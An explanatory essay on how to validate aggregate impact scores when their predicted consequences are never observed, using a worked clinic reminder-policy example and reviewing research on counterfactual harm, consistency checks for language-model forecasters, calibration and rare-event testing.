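# How to validate an aggregate impact score when the consequences it predicts are never observed

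## What an impact score adds up, and why its result cannot be checked directly

An aggregate impact score is one number that sums the predicted effects of a decision on the people it touches. To compute it, evaluators list the effects and estimate how likely each one is, how many people would face it and how bad it would be. They also decide how much each kind of effect should count, then multiply these numbers for each effect and add up the products. Cost-benefit analysis has much the same structure. The score lets people compare options with quite different consequences on one scale. However, many of the consequences are never observed, so nobody can check the score against what happened.

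Automated decision systems have made this difficulty more pressing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) surveys predictive tools in courts, hospitals, schools and job centres. It argues that developers benchmark most of these tools for predictive accuracy, while nobody has to answer for outcomes after deployment. For example, an observational study of an early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin suggested that it had weak or no effects on student success. An impact score is meant to fill this gap by predicting the consequences of a decision, but those predictions also need to be validated.

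### The formula, and a clinic

The score has this form:

score = sum over effects of (weight × people × probability × severity)

A higher score means more harm, so the option with the lower score is preferred. A component is any single input to the score (a probability, a count of people, a severity or a weight). The impact estimator is the person, model or procedure that produces the components and the total.

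Suppose a clinic with 10,000 patients runs an AI scheduling system that must choose between two reminder policies and also serves as the impact estimator. Option A sends text messages, and Option B phones patients during shorter hours. The score includes two effects.

The first effect is worsened illness, and its probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of three steps. Under A, a patient misses the appointment with probability 0.10, a missed appointment delays needed treatment with probability 0.05, and such a delay worsens the illness with probability 0.20. Phone calls lower the first probability to 0.04 and don't change the other two. The second effect is lost time, which 40% of patients suffer under A and 80% under B. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, worsened illness rates 0.3 and a little lost time rates 0.0005.

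| Option | Effect | Probability | Cases among 10,000 | Severity | Subtotal | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Worsened illness | 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001 | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.80 |
| A | Lost time | 0.4 | 4,000 | 0.0005 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| B | Worsened illness | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0004 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| B | Lost time | 0.8 | 8,000 | 0.0005 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.60 |

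A scores 2.60 and B scores 2.32, so the system picks B. B's six fewer illnesses lower its score by 1.08 points and the additional lost time raises it by 0.80, which leaves a difference of 0.28. After weighting, one worsened illness counts as much as the lost time of 900 people. Nobody at the clinic may ever have stated that exchange rate, and other weights could reverse the choice.

### Why the outcomes are missing

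Suppose the clinic adopts B and then wants to know whether 2.60 and 2.32 were right.

The ten illnesses predicted under A are an estimate of the counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened under the alternative decision. B's advantage is calculated from this estimate, but nobody received the text messages, so there is no record to check it against. Bail decisions have the same problem. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Utah in which some judges' files included a pretrial risk score and others did not. Among defendants whose files lacked the score, 9.8% were arrested again within two years when the judge and the tool both favoured release, against 23.1% when both opposed it. This difference cannot show that bail was the right decision for the second group, because nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved without it. Imai and colleagues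 object more generally that a risk score predicts what happens if no one intervenes, not what an intervention would change. For the clinic, a list of patients likely to miss an appointment does not identify which of them a phone call would bring in.

Someone also has to choose the baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient the standard treatment, but the patient dies of an allergic reaction to it. The doctor did harm compared with giving no treatment, but not compared with giving the standard treatment, because that is the treatment the doctor gave. For automated systems, Liu and colleagues take up the idea of a "bureaucratic counterfactual", the manual rules and categories that an organisation would fall back on without a model. A clinic that measures B against no reminders will report a much larger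 benefit than one that measures it against what the receptionist used to do.

Worsened illness is also a delayed effect, one that appears after the clinic must judge the score. A treatment missed in March may worsen a patient's illness the following year, but the policy comes up for review in June. In such cases, evaluators often use a proxy outcome, an observable result that stands in for the unobserved one.

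Lost time is a diffuse effect, meaning that it is too small to detect in any one person but large in total. Patients don't complain about losing a few minutes, and the loss doesn't appear in their medical records. Yet lost time makes up 1.60 of B's 2.32 points, more than two thirds of the score.

A trial would help with the first of these problems, and the clinic could in principle run one, but it would expect few cases. If the true expected counts are ten cases under A and four under B, chance alone could lead to anywhere from about four to seventeen cases under A and one to eight under B, so a count of seven would be unsurprising under either policy. To distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.04% with the customary 80% power at the 5% significance level, the clinic would need about 30,000 patients in each arm, which is six times its whole list.

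### What even a perfect trial leaves open

Another limit remains however large the sample is. Statisticians describe it with potential outcomes. Each patient has two: Y(A), what would happen under text reminders, and Y(B), what would happen under phone calls. A randomized trial estimates the average of Y(A) from one group and the average of Y(B) from the other, and the difference is the average effect of the choice. The trial does not show how the two outcomes pair up within a patient, because we observe only one of them for each patient.

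Suppose 10% of patients in a trial have bad outcomes under one option and 12% under another. How many patients does the first option harm, meaning they do badly under it but would have done well under the second?

| How the outcomes pair up | Bad under both | Bad only under the first | Bad only under the second | Well under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap as large as possible | 10% | 0% | 2% | 88% |
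| Independent | 1.2% | 8.8% | 10.8% | 79.2% |
| No overlap | 0% | 10% | 12% | 78% |

Every row reproduces the trial's results exactly. The share harmed by the first option could be anything from 0% to 10%, while the average advantage stays at two percentage points.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that limits of this kind are the tightest that the data allow. The upper limit is the share of patients who do badly under the first option or the share who do well under the second, whichever is smaller. The lower limit is the amount by which the first option is worse on average, or zero if it is better. Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose that in one half of the population 4% have bad outcomes under the first option and 20% under the second, while in the other half the figures are 16% and 4%. The overall figures are still 10% and 12%, but the lower limit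 rises to 6% of the whole population, because the first option is worse by 12 points in the second half. The range narrows to a single figure only when the patients' known characteristics determine the outcome under at least one of the options.

So at the clinic, "six fewer illnesses" could mean that switching from A to B spares six patients and harms none, or that it spares ten and harms four, perhaps because those four would have read a text at work but cannot take a call there.

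The clinic's score is the same under these readings because it uses only the average result under each option, which a large enough trial could estimate. The pairing matters when someone wants to give more weight to harm the decision causes than to harm it fails to prevent.

### The dispute over counterfactual scores

Several statisticians have proposed scores of this second kind, often as a rendering of "first, do no harm". Suppose the clinic's score counts double any patient who falls ill under B but would have stayed well under A, and let h be the number of such patients. B then spares 6 + h patients and harms h. With the doubling, its advantage is 6 − h cases, worth 0.18 × (6 − h) points. If h is 0, that is 1.08 points, more than the 0.80 points of additional lost time, so B scores higher. If h is 2, it is only 0.72 points, and A scores higher. Even a perfect trial would show only that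 h is between 0 and 4, so no trial could settle which option scores higher.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". They doubt that a patient has a settled outcome under a treatment never given, unless the whole future is fixed in advance. They also say that the assumptions needed to estimate individual harm will almost never hold, and that it is unclear how even an exact estimate would help a doctor. Their sharpest objection is ethical. If 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it, the treatment might harm up to 21% of them. Dawid and Senn argue that it is still right to treat everyone, because fewer people recover whenever a counterfactual score recommends something else.

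Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, say they promote neither side, though most of their considerations count against the counterfactual one. One consideration is that patients will almost never learn whether they were harmed, spared or unaffected, so nobody can evaluate a policy based on counterfactual harm by direct observation, even afterwards.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl answered with an example meant to show that only a counterfactual analysis would catch a harmful drug. Among the men in it, the drug cut deaths by 28 percentage points on average, yet combining the trial with data on what patients chose for themselves put the share killed by the drug at 21%. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reanalysed the case, splitting the men according to whether they would have chosen the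 drug themselves. It raised deaths by 70 points among those who would not, and cut them by 70 among those who would. Ordinary averages therefore revealed the harm, in a group that a doctor can identify by asking. They also prove that, when the two kinds of data can properly be combined, the counterfactual analysis and the comparison of averages detect harm in exactly the same cases, though the proof does not cover how much harm there is. The result suggests a simple step for the clinic, which is to ask patients how they would like to be reminded and compare the averages within each group.

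Another objection is that counterfactual scores are incoherent. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, compare a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7, and give a death caused by switching twice the weight of a life saved by it. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, switching to the safer gun saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills with probability 5/42. The value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the rule recommends staying with the deadlier gun. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, build a hypothetical case in which three ways to handle latent tuberculosis are compared in pairs by how many patients each leaves better off. Strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment, and weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones, but leaving patients untreated beats weak antibiotics for at least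 two thirds of them. This ranking is circular, so the score can hardly guide a choice among the three.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) give the fullest reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They start from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent preference under uncertainty, such as transitivity. They prove that counterfactual scores satisfy these axioms if the preferences range over full sets of potential outcomes. The paradoxes appear when the same preferences are treated as preferences over realized outcomes alone. The paper also applies the roulette numbers to a bail hearing, where cash bail raises the share of defendants without a new arrest from 83% to 86%. On the independence assumption, though, bail also causes a new arrest for 12% of all defendants, who would otherwise have had none, so a judge who declines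 to impose it does not seem foolish.

This answers the charge of incoherence, at least on the domain that Koch and colleagues choose, but it helps much less with checking a score. They accept that the data can, in general, identify the expected value of a counterfactual score only if the score is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on one potential outcome. The doubled penalty above is not additive. When there are only two options, as in the clinic's choice, an additive counterfactual score ranks policies just as some ordinary score would, so any version that gives a new ranking is not checkable, because it depends on h. An estimator who wants the doubled penalty may have good moral reasons for it, but should then report the result as a range. With three or more options, additive scores can express more than ordinary ones, so a checkable score can give a new ranking.

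### What a score can claim

The clinic's numbers could support a claim about ranking (B does less harm than A), about magnitude (B does 0.28 points less harm) or about a threshold. For example, if any policy scoring above 2.5 must go to a review board, A would go and B would not. These claims fail under different errors. If every harm is actually 10% higher than predicted, the true scores are 2.86 for A and 2.55 for B. The ranking still holds, but both magnitudes are wrong and B should have gone to the board. If instead a missed appointment delays a needed treatment with probability 0.02 rather than 0.05, the true scores are 1.52 for A and 1.89 for B. B is still below the threshold, but it does more harm than A. A validator therefore has to know which claim the clinic intends to act on before deciding what to test.

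A score can also be reliable without being valid. It is reliable if repeated runs, or different estimators, give the same answer for the same case, and valid if that answer tracks the harm. The scheduling system might return 2.32 for B on all fifty runs and have the delay probability wrong every time. Fixed software is repeatable by construction, yet the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, missed 67% of sepsis patients in an external validation while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients, as Liu and colleagues recount. Poor reliability is disqualifying by itself, because an estimator whose scores vary by a whole point from run to run cannot support a ranking that depends on a difference of 0.28. Reliability tests are easy to run because they need no outcomes, and they are easily misreported as tests of validity.

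No one check reaches every component, and observation cannot settle the weights at all.

| Part of the score | In the clinic | Check that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an early step | Missed appointments, 0.10 and 0.04 | Calibration: do events given 10% happen about 10% of the time? |
| Probability of a late step | Delay worsens illness, 0.20 | A proxy outcome that appears sooner; a backtest, which runs the estimator on past decisions |
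| Number of people | 10,000 patients | The clinic's own records |
| Severity | 0.3 and 0.0005 | Inter-rater reliability: do different raters give the same case the same rating? |
| Weight | 0.6 and 0.4 | Sensitivity analysis: does the choice change when the weights do? |
| Difference between options | Six fewer illnesses, 4,000 more people losing time | A randomised trial, for averages only and if large enough |
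| The total | 2.60 against 2.32 | Internal consistency of the estimator's answers; a simulated world, where the true effects are known by construction |

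## Checking that the estimates agree with one another

Internal consistency is the easiest of these checks because it needs no outcome data. A validator collects estimates for several related questions and looks for ones that cannot all be true. The clinic could do this before phoning any patients.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form of a consistency check. Suppose that whenever inputs stand in a relation P, the true answers must stand in a relation Q. If the estimator's answers for such inputs do not satisfy Q, at least one answer is wrong, though the check does not identify which. For example, the probability that a patient misses an appointment and becomes ill as a result cannot exceed the probability that the patient misses the appointment. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing.

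Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays at a superhuman level. When a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who is winning. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, the engine's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). So an estimator can be excellent overall and still fail some checks, and a failed check refutes particular answers rather than everything the estimator produces.

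They also gave the language model GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. In 78 cases the model refused bail, then granted it after the researchers had made the record worse. The two answers in each case cannot both be right, even though, as with the Utah defendants, nobody can observe what would have happened under the other decision.

### Rules for probabilities

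*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tests forecasts against ten rules that any set of probabilities must obey. Five of the rules appear below with the clinic's figures for text reminders (Option A), where p(X) is the estimator's probability for X.

| Rule | What must hold | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(X) + p(not X) = 1 | If 10% of patients miss the appointment, 90% keep it |
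| Consequence | If X implies Y, p(X) ≤ p(Y) | Missing the appointment and falling ill from it has a probability of at most 0.10 |
| Conjunction | p(X and Y) is at most the smaller of p(X) and p(Y), and at least p(X) + p(Y) − 1 or zero | Missing the appointment (0.10) and losing time (0.40) both happen with a probability between 0 and 0.10 |
| Conditional | p(X) × p(Y given X) = p(X and Y) | Missing the appointment and having treatment delayed by it: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
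| Expected evidence | p(Y) = p(Y given X) × p(X) + p(Y given not X) × p(not X) | If delay has probability 0.05 after a missed appointment and 0.01 after a kept one, it has probability 0.014 overall |

The clinic's illness estimate extends the conditional rule to three steps. If someone asks the system directly for the probability that all three steps happen, the answer must match the product of the three steps' probabilities, 0.001.

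A language model's answers vary a little from run to run, so a strict pass-or-fail test would reject almost every estimator. But when Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times, this random variation accounted for less than 20% of the large inconsistencies.

Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a breach by treating the stated probabilities as prices in a betting market. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it does not. The size of the breach is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee whatever happens. If the estimator gives p for an event and q for its negation, this comes to

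−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Suppose an estimator assigns a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The trader does best by moving these prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the event and gains 0.117 on the negation. If it does not happen, the trader gains 0.096 on the event and loses 0.086 on the negation. The profit is about 0.01 either way, and Paleka and colleagues count an inconsistency that yields this much or more as a failure.

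That threshold is too lenient for the rare events in an impact score. Under phone calls (Option B), the system estimates the chance that a missed appointment delays a patient's treatment at 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, and the chance that the illness then worsens at 0.20, which implies a joint probability of 0.0004. Suppose the system gives 0.0008 when asked for the joint probability directly. The arbitrage measure of this breach is 0.00007, less than a hundredth of the threshold. But the predicted illnesses under B double from four to eight, and B's score rises from 2.32 to 3.04, above A's 2.60. A validator should therefore convert each breach into points of the score and compare it with the margin between the options, which is 0.28 here.

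### Rules for the score itself

An impact score must also obey rules that follow from its own formula:

- Swapping the decision and the baseline reverses the sign. If moving from A to B changes the harm by −0.28, moving from B to A changes it by +0.28.
- Doubling the number of people doubles the total. With 20,000 patients, A scores 5.20 and B scores 4.64.
- Splitting one effect into two leaves the sum unchanged.
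- Rewording the question changes nothing.

The first three checks pass automatically if a spreadsheet does the arithmetic and the components stay fixed. They test the estimator only when it must produce its components from scratch for each version of the question.

A validator can apply the splitting rule to the time patients lose under B. For all 10,000 patients together, the system estimates that 80% lose time, which makes 8,000 people and 1.60 points. When asked separately about the 6,000 patients of working age and the 4,000 older ones, the system estimates 97% and 92%. That makes 5,820 + 3,680 = 9,500 people, and 9,500 × 0.0005 × 0.4 = 1.90 points, which raises B's total to 2.62. If splitting leaves A's lost time at 0.80 points, A now scores lower than B. The 0.30-point difference between the two estimates for B is larger than the original margin between A and B, so the system's answers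 cannot support the ranking until someone finds out which estimate is wrong.

These rules hold only under certain conditions, and a validator who overlooks them can report a breach where there is none. Doubling the patients doubles the total only if the probabilities stay the same. If the staff who phone 10,000 patients cannot reach 20,000, a larger share will miss appointments and the true total will more than double, so the question should specify that the staff doubles too. Rewording can also produce false breaches, because two phrasings can describe slightly different events. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand for this reason, but acknowledge that some unsound ones may remain.

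They also warn that the checks are unsuitable for predictions that influence their own outcome. For example, if the clinic sends an extra reminder to every patient with a high predicted risk, the prediction changes who turns up.

The sign rule does not apply to the counterfactual scores that give double weight to harm caused by a decision. If phoning spares six patients and harms none, the move to B scores as six cases better and the move back to A as twelve cases worse. This asymmetry is deliberate, so a validator should not count it as an error.

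### Testing all the probabilities together

Testing one or two events at a time can miss contradictions that involve more. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 50% to each of three causes of a missed appointment (forgetting, transport and work) and zero to any two of them occurring together. Every pair passes the conjunction rule, because two events at 50% can be mutually exclusive, but all three can't be, because their probabilities add up to 150%.

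A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti covers all such cases. A Dutch book is a combination of bets on the events, bought or sold at the stated probabilities, that makes money for the bettor whatever happens. De Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists if and only if the stated probabilities all fit into a single probability distribution.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, uses the theorem to test language models. The validator first lists every combination of events that could occur. If the bettor stakes bᵢ on event i (a negative stake means selling the bet), the profit in a given combination is

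sum over events of bᵢ × (1 if event i happens and 0 if not, minus the stated probability of event i).

A linear program, a standard optimisation method, then finds the stakes that maximise the worst-case profit, with the sizes of the stakes adding up to no more than 1. The probabilities are coherent if this maximum profit is zero, and the larger it is, the worse they conflict. Against the estimator that gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the bettor sells half a bet on each, collects 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 and pays out 0.50 whichever happens. The guaranteed profit of 0.05 differs from the 0.01 above because prices here do not move as the bettor trades.

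The program runs quickly, but the list of combinations can double with each added event, and twenty unrelated yes-or-no events produce more than a million combinations. The clinic would do better to test one effect at a time.

Andrews claims that this test is exhaustive, meaning that if a model passes, no other test of the same answers can show that it is incoherent. No list of separate rules can guarantee that. But the test covers only the answers already collected, and the next question may still expose a contradiction. Andrews also says that coherence is not enough. A coherent model can still be badly calibrated, so the test complements rather than replaces tests that use real outcomes.

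The same paper suggests a way to test the weights for consistency, based on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about choices under a budget. The clinic could give the system 10 units of money to divide between preventing illness and saving patients' time. Suppose the system buys 4 units of prevention and 2 of time when prevention costs 2 per unit and time costs 1, but buys 2 of prevention and 4 of time when the prices are swapped. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for only 8 of its 10 units of money, so its two choices imply opposite preferences, and no fixed set of weights can produce both. A system that passes the test may still have weights that people would reject, such as counting one worsened illness as equal to the lost time of 900 people.

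### Whether consistent estimators are more accurate

If more consistent estimates were also more accurate, a validator could check consistency in place of outcomes that are never observed. Paleka and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all of which resolved that summer. From these they built about 5,000 sets of logically related questions. The forecasters were language models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and several sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers correlated each forecaster's average breach of consistency with its Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better.

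In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 questions drawn from news stories. They rewarded it for accuracy and calibration, but not for consistency. They compared its consistency breaches before and after training, using a set of questions from Paleka and colleagues that run to 2028. The table shows both sets of results, with breaches on the arbitrage measure.

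| Rule | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news questions | OpenForecaster's breach before training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Conjunction ("and") | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
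| Disjunction ("or") | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
| p(X) + p(Y) = p(X or Y) + p(X and Y) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% |
| p(X or Y) = p(X) + p(Y but not X) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% |
| Conditional, two steps | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Conditional, three steps | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
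| All ten | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

A positive correlation means that the forecasters with larger breaches were also less accurate. The conditional rules have the strongest correlations on both sets of questions. This is encouraging for the clinic, because its illness estimate is a chain of conditional probabilities. The correlation for the negation rule, the simplest rule, is positive on one set and negative on the other.

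But I would not put much weight on these correlations, because a stronger model tends to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that involves no forecasting, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the forecasting sites' questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations for all ten rules together, 0.62 and 0.49, are only a little higher.

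OpenForecaster's results further weaken the evidence linking consistency to accuracy. Its accuracy and calibration improved on questions from May to August 2025 that it had not trained on, yet its breaches of the negation check grew by almost half and its breaches of the three-step conditional check hardly changed. The paper's main text reports a 44% overall improvement on the arbitrage measure, but its appendix table shows 15%, which matches the average of the table's ten rows.

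### Whether repairing a breach helps

Making an estimator more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaces its answers with the prices the trader would set. It broke the rules they had applied by smaller margins, but neither its accuracy nor its consistency on other rules reliably improved. They point out that a forecaster can pass the negation, rewording and expected-evidence rules by answering 50% to everything. Similarly, an impact estimator that returns zero harm for every decision passes the sign, doubling, splitting and rewording rules perfectly.

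Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, illustrate the difficulty with an election example. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These probabilities can't both be right, and the smallest repair sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, the repair improves both forecasts, but if they are 40% and 30%, it changes the correct forecast of 40% to 45%.

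Their own method uses the reasoning behind the forecasts. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, answered 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, along with related questions that another model had generated. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read the related forecasts together with their reasoning and revise them. They compared it with several alternatives:

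| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in breaches of "these must add up to 1" | Change in breaches of the consequence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten runs on the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest repair | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
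| GPT-5.1 instructed to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The trained model cut breaches by 82% to 90%, depending on the type, and became more accurate. But the two methods that removed every breach were much less accurate, and GPT-5.1 became less accurate than before. Dropping the penalty for inconsistency made no significant difference to the Brier score, whereas removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. Consistency and accuracy can therefore improve together, but the accuracy gain seems to come mainly from the reasoning.

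The clinic should therefore look at how the system arrived at its conflicting estimates of lost time rather than average them. Perhaps the 80% covers only patients who answer the phone, while the 97% and 92% also include those who have to call back. In that case, the definition of lost time is ambiguous, and the clinic can fix it.

### How far a pass can be trusted

Passing a consistency check is stronger evidence when the validator has searched hard for failures. When Fluri and colleagues used a search algorithm to find chess positions where the engine would fail, they found up to nine times as many severe failures as with random positions. A few dozen randomly chosen questions are therefore a weak test of an impact score. It makes more sense to concentrate on the components that could reverse the choice, such as the share of patients who lose time under B.

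The evidence on accuracy also comes from questions that resolved soon after the forecasts, since measuring accuracy requires outcomes. Paleka and colleagues have released 3,000 sets of related questions that resolve by 2028. They hypothesise that the correlation extends to longer horizons, but nobody can confirm this yet. These forecasting studies also test only probabilities, not severities, weights, or the totals that combine them.

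The clinic's system could estimate the chance that a missed appointment delays treatment at 0.05 in every wording and combination, and pass all of these checks. If the true figure is 0.02, A still does less harm than B.

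## Testing the probabilities that can be scored

Comparing probabilities with observed outcomes can reveal errors that every consistency check misses, but only in the parts of the score whose outcomes someone will eventually record.

### Sorting the probabilities

A resolvable question is a forecasting question whose answer will be known by a stated date. For each probability in the score, the validator checks when a record will show the answer. If the answer will come too late or never, the validator looks for a closely related question that is resolvable in time. Suppose the clinic starts phoning patients in March and reviews the policy in June.

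| Probability in the score | When the answer appears | A question the clinic can score |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointment under phone calls (Option B), 0.04 | Within days | Will this patient check in for the appointment on 12 March? |
| Lost time under B, 0.80 | Soon, if someone asks | Will this patient, surveyed on 31 March, report losing at least five minutes to the reminder? |
| Delay after a missed appointment, 0.05 | Within months | Will this patient, who missed an appointment in March and needs treatment, still be untreated on 31 May? |
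| Worsening after a delay, 0.20 | Next year | Will this patient, whose treatment is late, have an emergency admission by 15 June? |
| Missed appointment under text messages (Option A), 0.10 | Never, once B replaces A | Will at least 10% of patients miss their March appointments at a nearby clinic that still sends texts? |

The questions about emergency admissions and the nearby clinic are substitutes for the consequences that cannot be observed. Forecasting them accurately is evidence of the estimator's good judgement, but the answers do not show whether the probabilities in the score are correct.

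Each question needs a date and a named record that will settle it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that past long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to judge, and that agencies may stop measuring the variable before the answer is due.

Writing forecasting questions by hand is slow. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models with web access to draft 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company reports. Other models rejected questions that looked vague, trivial or hard to resolve, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. An expert checked 100 of these by hand and found three that nobody could properly resolve and four that the automated resolver had got wrong.

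The resolver had particular trouble confirming that an obscure event had not happened, since a search that finds nothing may have missed it. The clinic will have the same problem, because a patient with no treatment on file may have been treated elsewhere. Errors in checking outcomes matter most for rare events. If a records search wrongly flags one patient in a thousand as having worsened, it adds about ten false cases to the ten that the system predicts under A.

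### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over a set of forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The score is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) shows why counting correct guesses is not enough. If an event has a true probability of 0.6, a forecaster who says 0.6 and one who says 1 are right equally often, because both favor the more likely outcome, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40 respectively.

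Once the validator has grouped the forecasts by stated probability, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and its observed frequency, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between a group's observed frequency and the overall frequency (the base rate), averaged in the same way. It is high when the forecaster separates cases that turn out differently. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and is the same for every forecaster.

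Suppose that before the switch to phone calls, the system forecast 100 appointments with text reminders, and patients missed ten of them.

| Stated probability | Appointments | Missed | Observed frequency | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0032 |
| 0.10 | 30 | 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.0020 | 0.0080 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.0020 | 0.0112 |

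The uncertainty is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.0020 − 0.0112 + 0.0900 = 0.0808.

A reliability diagram plots stated probabilities on the horizontal axis and observed frequencies on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.40 is below the diagonal, at 0.30, because the system overstated the risk. The expected calibration error is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts at each point, and is 0.02 here. The gap at 0.40 could easily be luck. If the true probability in that group were 0.40, six or fewer of the 20 patients would miss their appointments about a quarter of the time.

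If a forecaster gives every patient the base rate of 0.10, the calibration plot has a single point, exactly on the diagonal. The calibration error and the resolution are both zero, and the Brier score is 0.09, worse than the system's. Because every patient gets the same forecast, a receptionist can't use it to decide whom to call first.

An impact score uses only the sum of the forecasts across patients, so their average has to be accurate. The system's forecasts in the table average 0.12, which would raise the predicted illnesses under A from 10 to 12 and A's score by 0.36 points, more than the margin between the options. The base-rate forecaster predicts the correct total despite its worse Brier score.

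The impact score does need resolution between the options. Suppose an estimator gives every patient 0.07 under both policies. If the validator pools equal numbers of patients from each, the estimator looks perfectly calibrated, because 0.07 is the average of the two policies' rates, 0.10 and 0.04. Yet it would score A at 2.06 and B at 2.86 and recommend A. The validator should therefore draw a separate diagram for each option and compare the average forecast with the observed rate in each.

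### Rare events

The system estimates the probability of worsened illness as 0.001 under A and 0.0004 under B. A reliability diagram with ten equal bins groups both estimates with every other forecast up to 0.10. The Brier score is hardly more sensitive. If the true probability is 0.0004, the expected score for a forecast of 0.001 is worse than for a forecast of 0.0004 by only 0.0006², or 0.00000036.

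Testing small probabilities by counting cases takes many patients. If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the rule of three, which says that after n cases without an occurrence, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a clinic that follows 500 patients and finds no worsened illness, the bound is 0.006, six times the figure for A. Lowering it to 0.001 would take 3,000 patients with no cases, and lowering it to 0.0004 would take 7,500. If 0.001 is correct, though, about three of those 3,000 patients will fall ill, so the clinic will probably need even more.

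Testing each step separately works better for the early steps. The table below shows a case in which all 10,000 patients have one appointment under B, the clinic waits for every outcome, and the results match the predictions exactly.

| Probability under B | Cases that test it | Occurrences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointment, 0.04 | 10,000 | 400 | 0.036 to 0.044 |
| Delay after a missed appointment, 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
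| Worsening after a delay, 0.20 | 20 | 4 | 0.06 to 0.44 |
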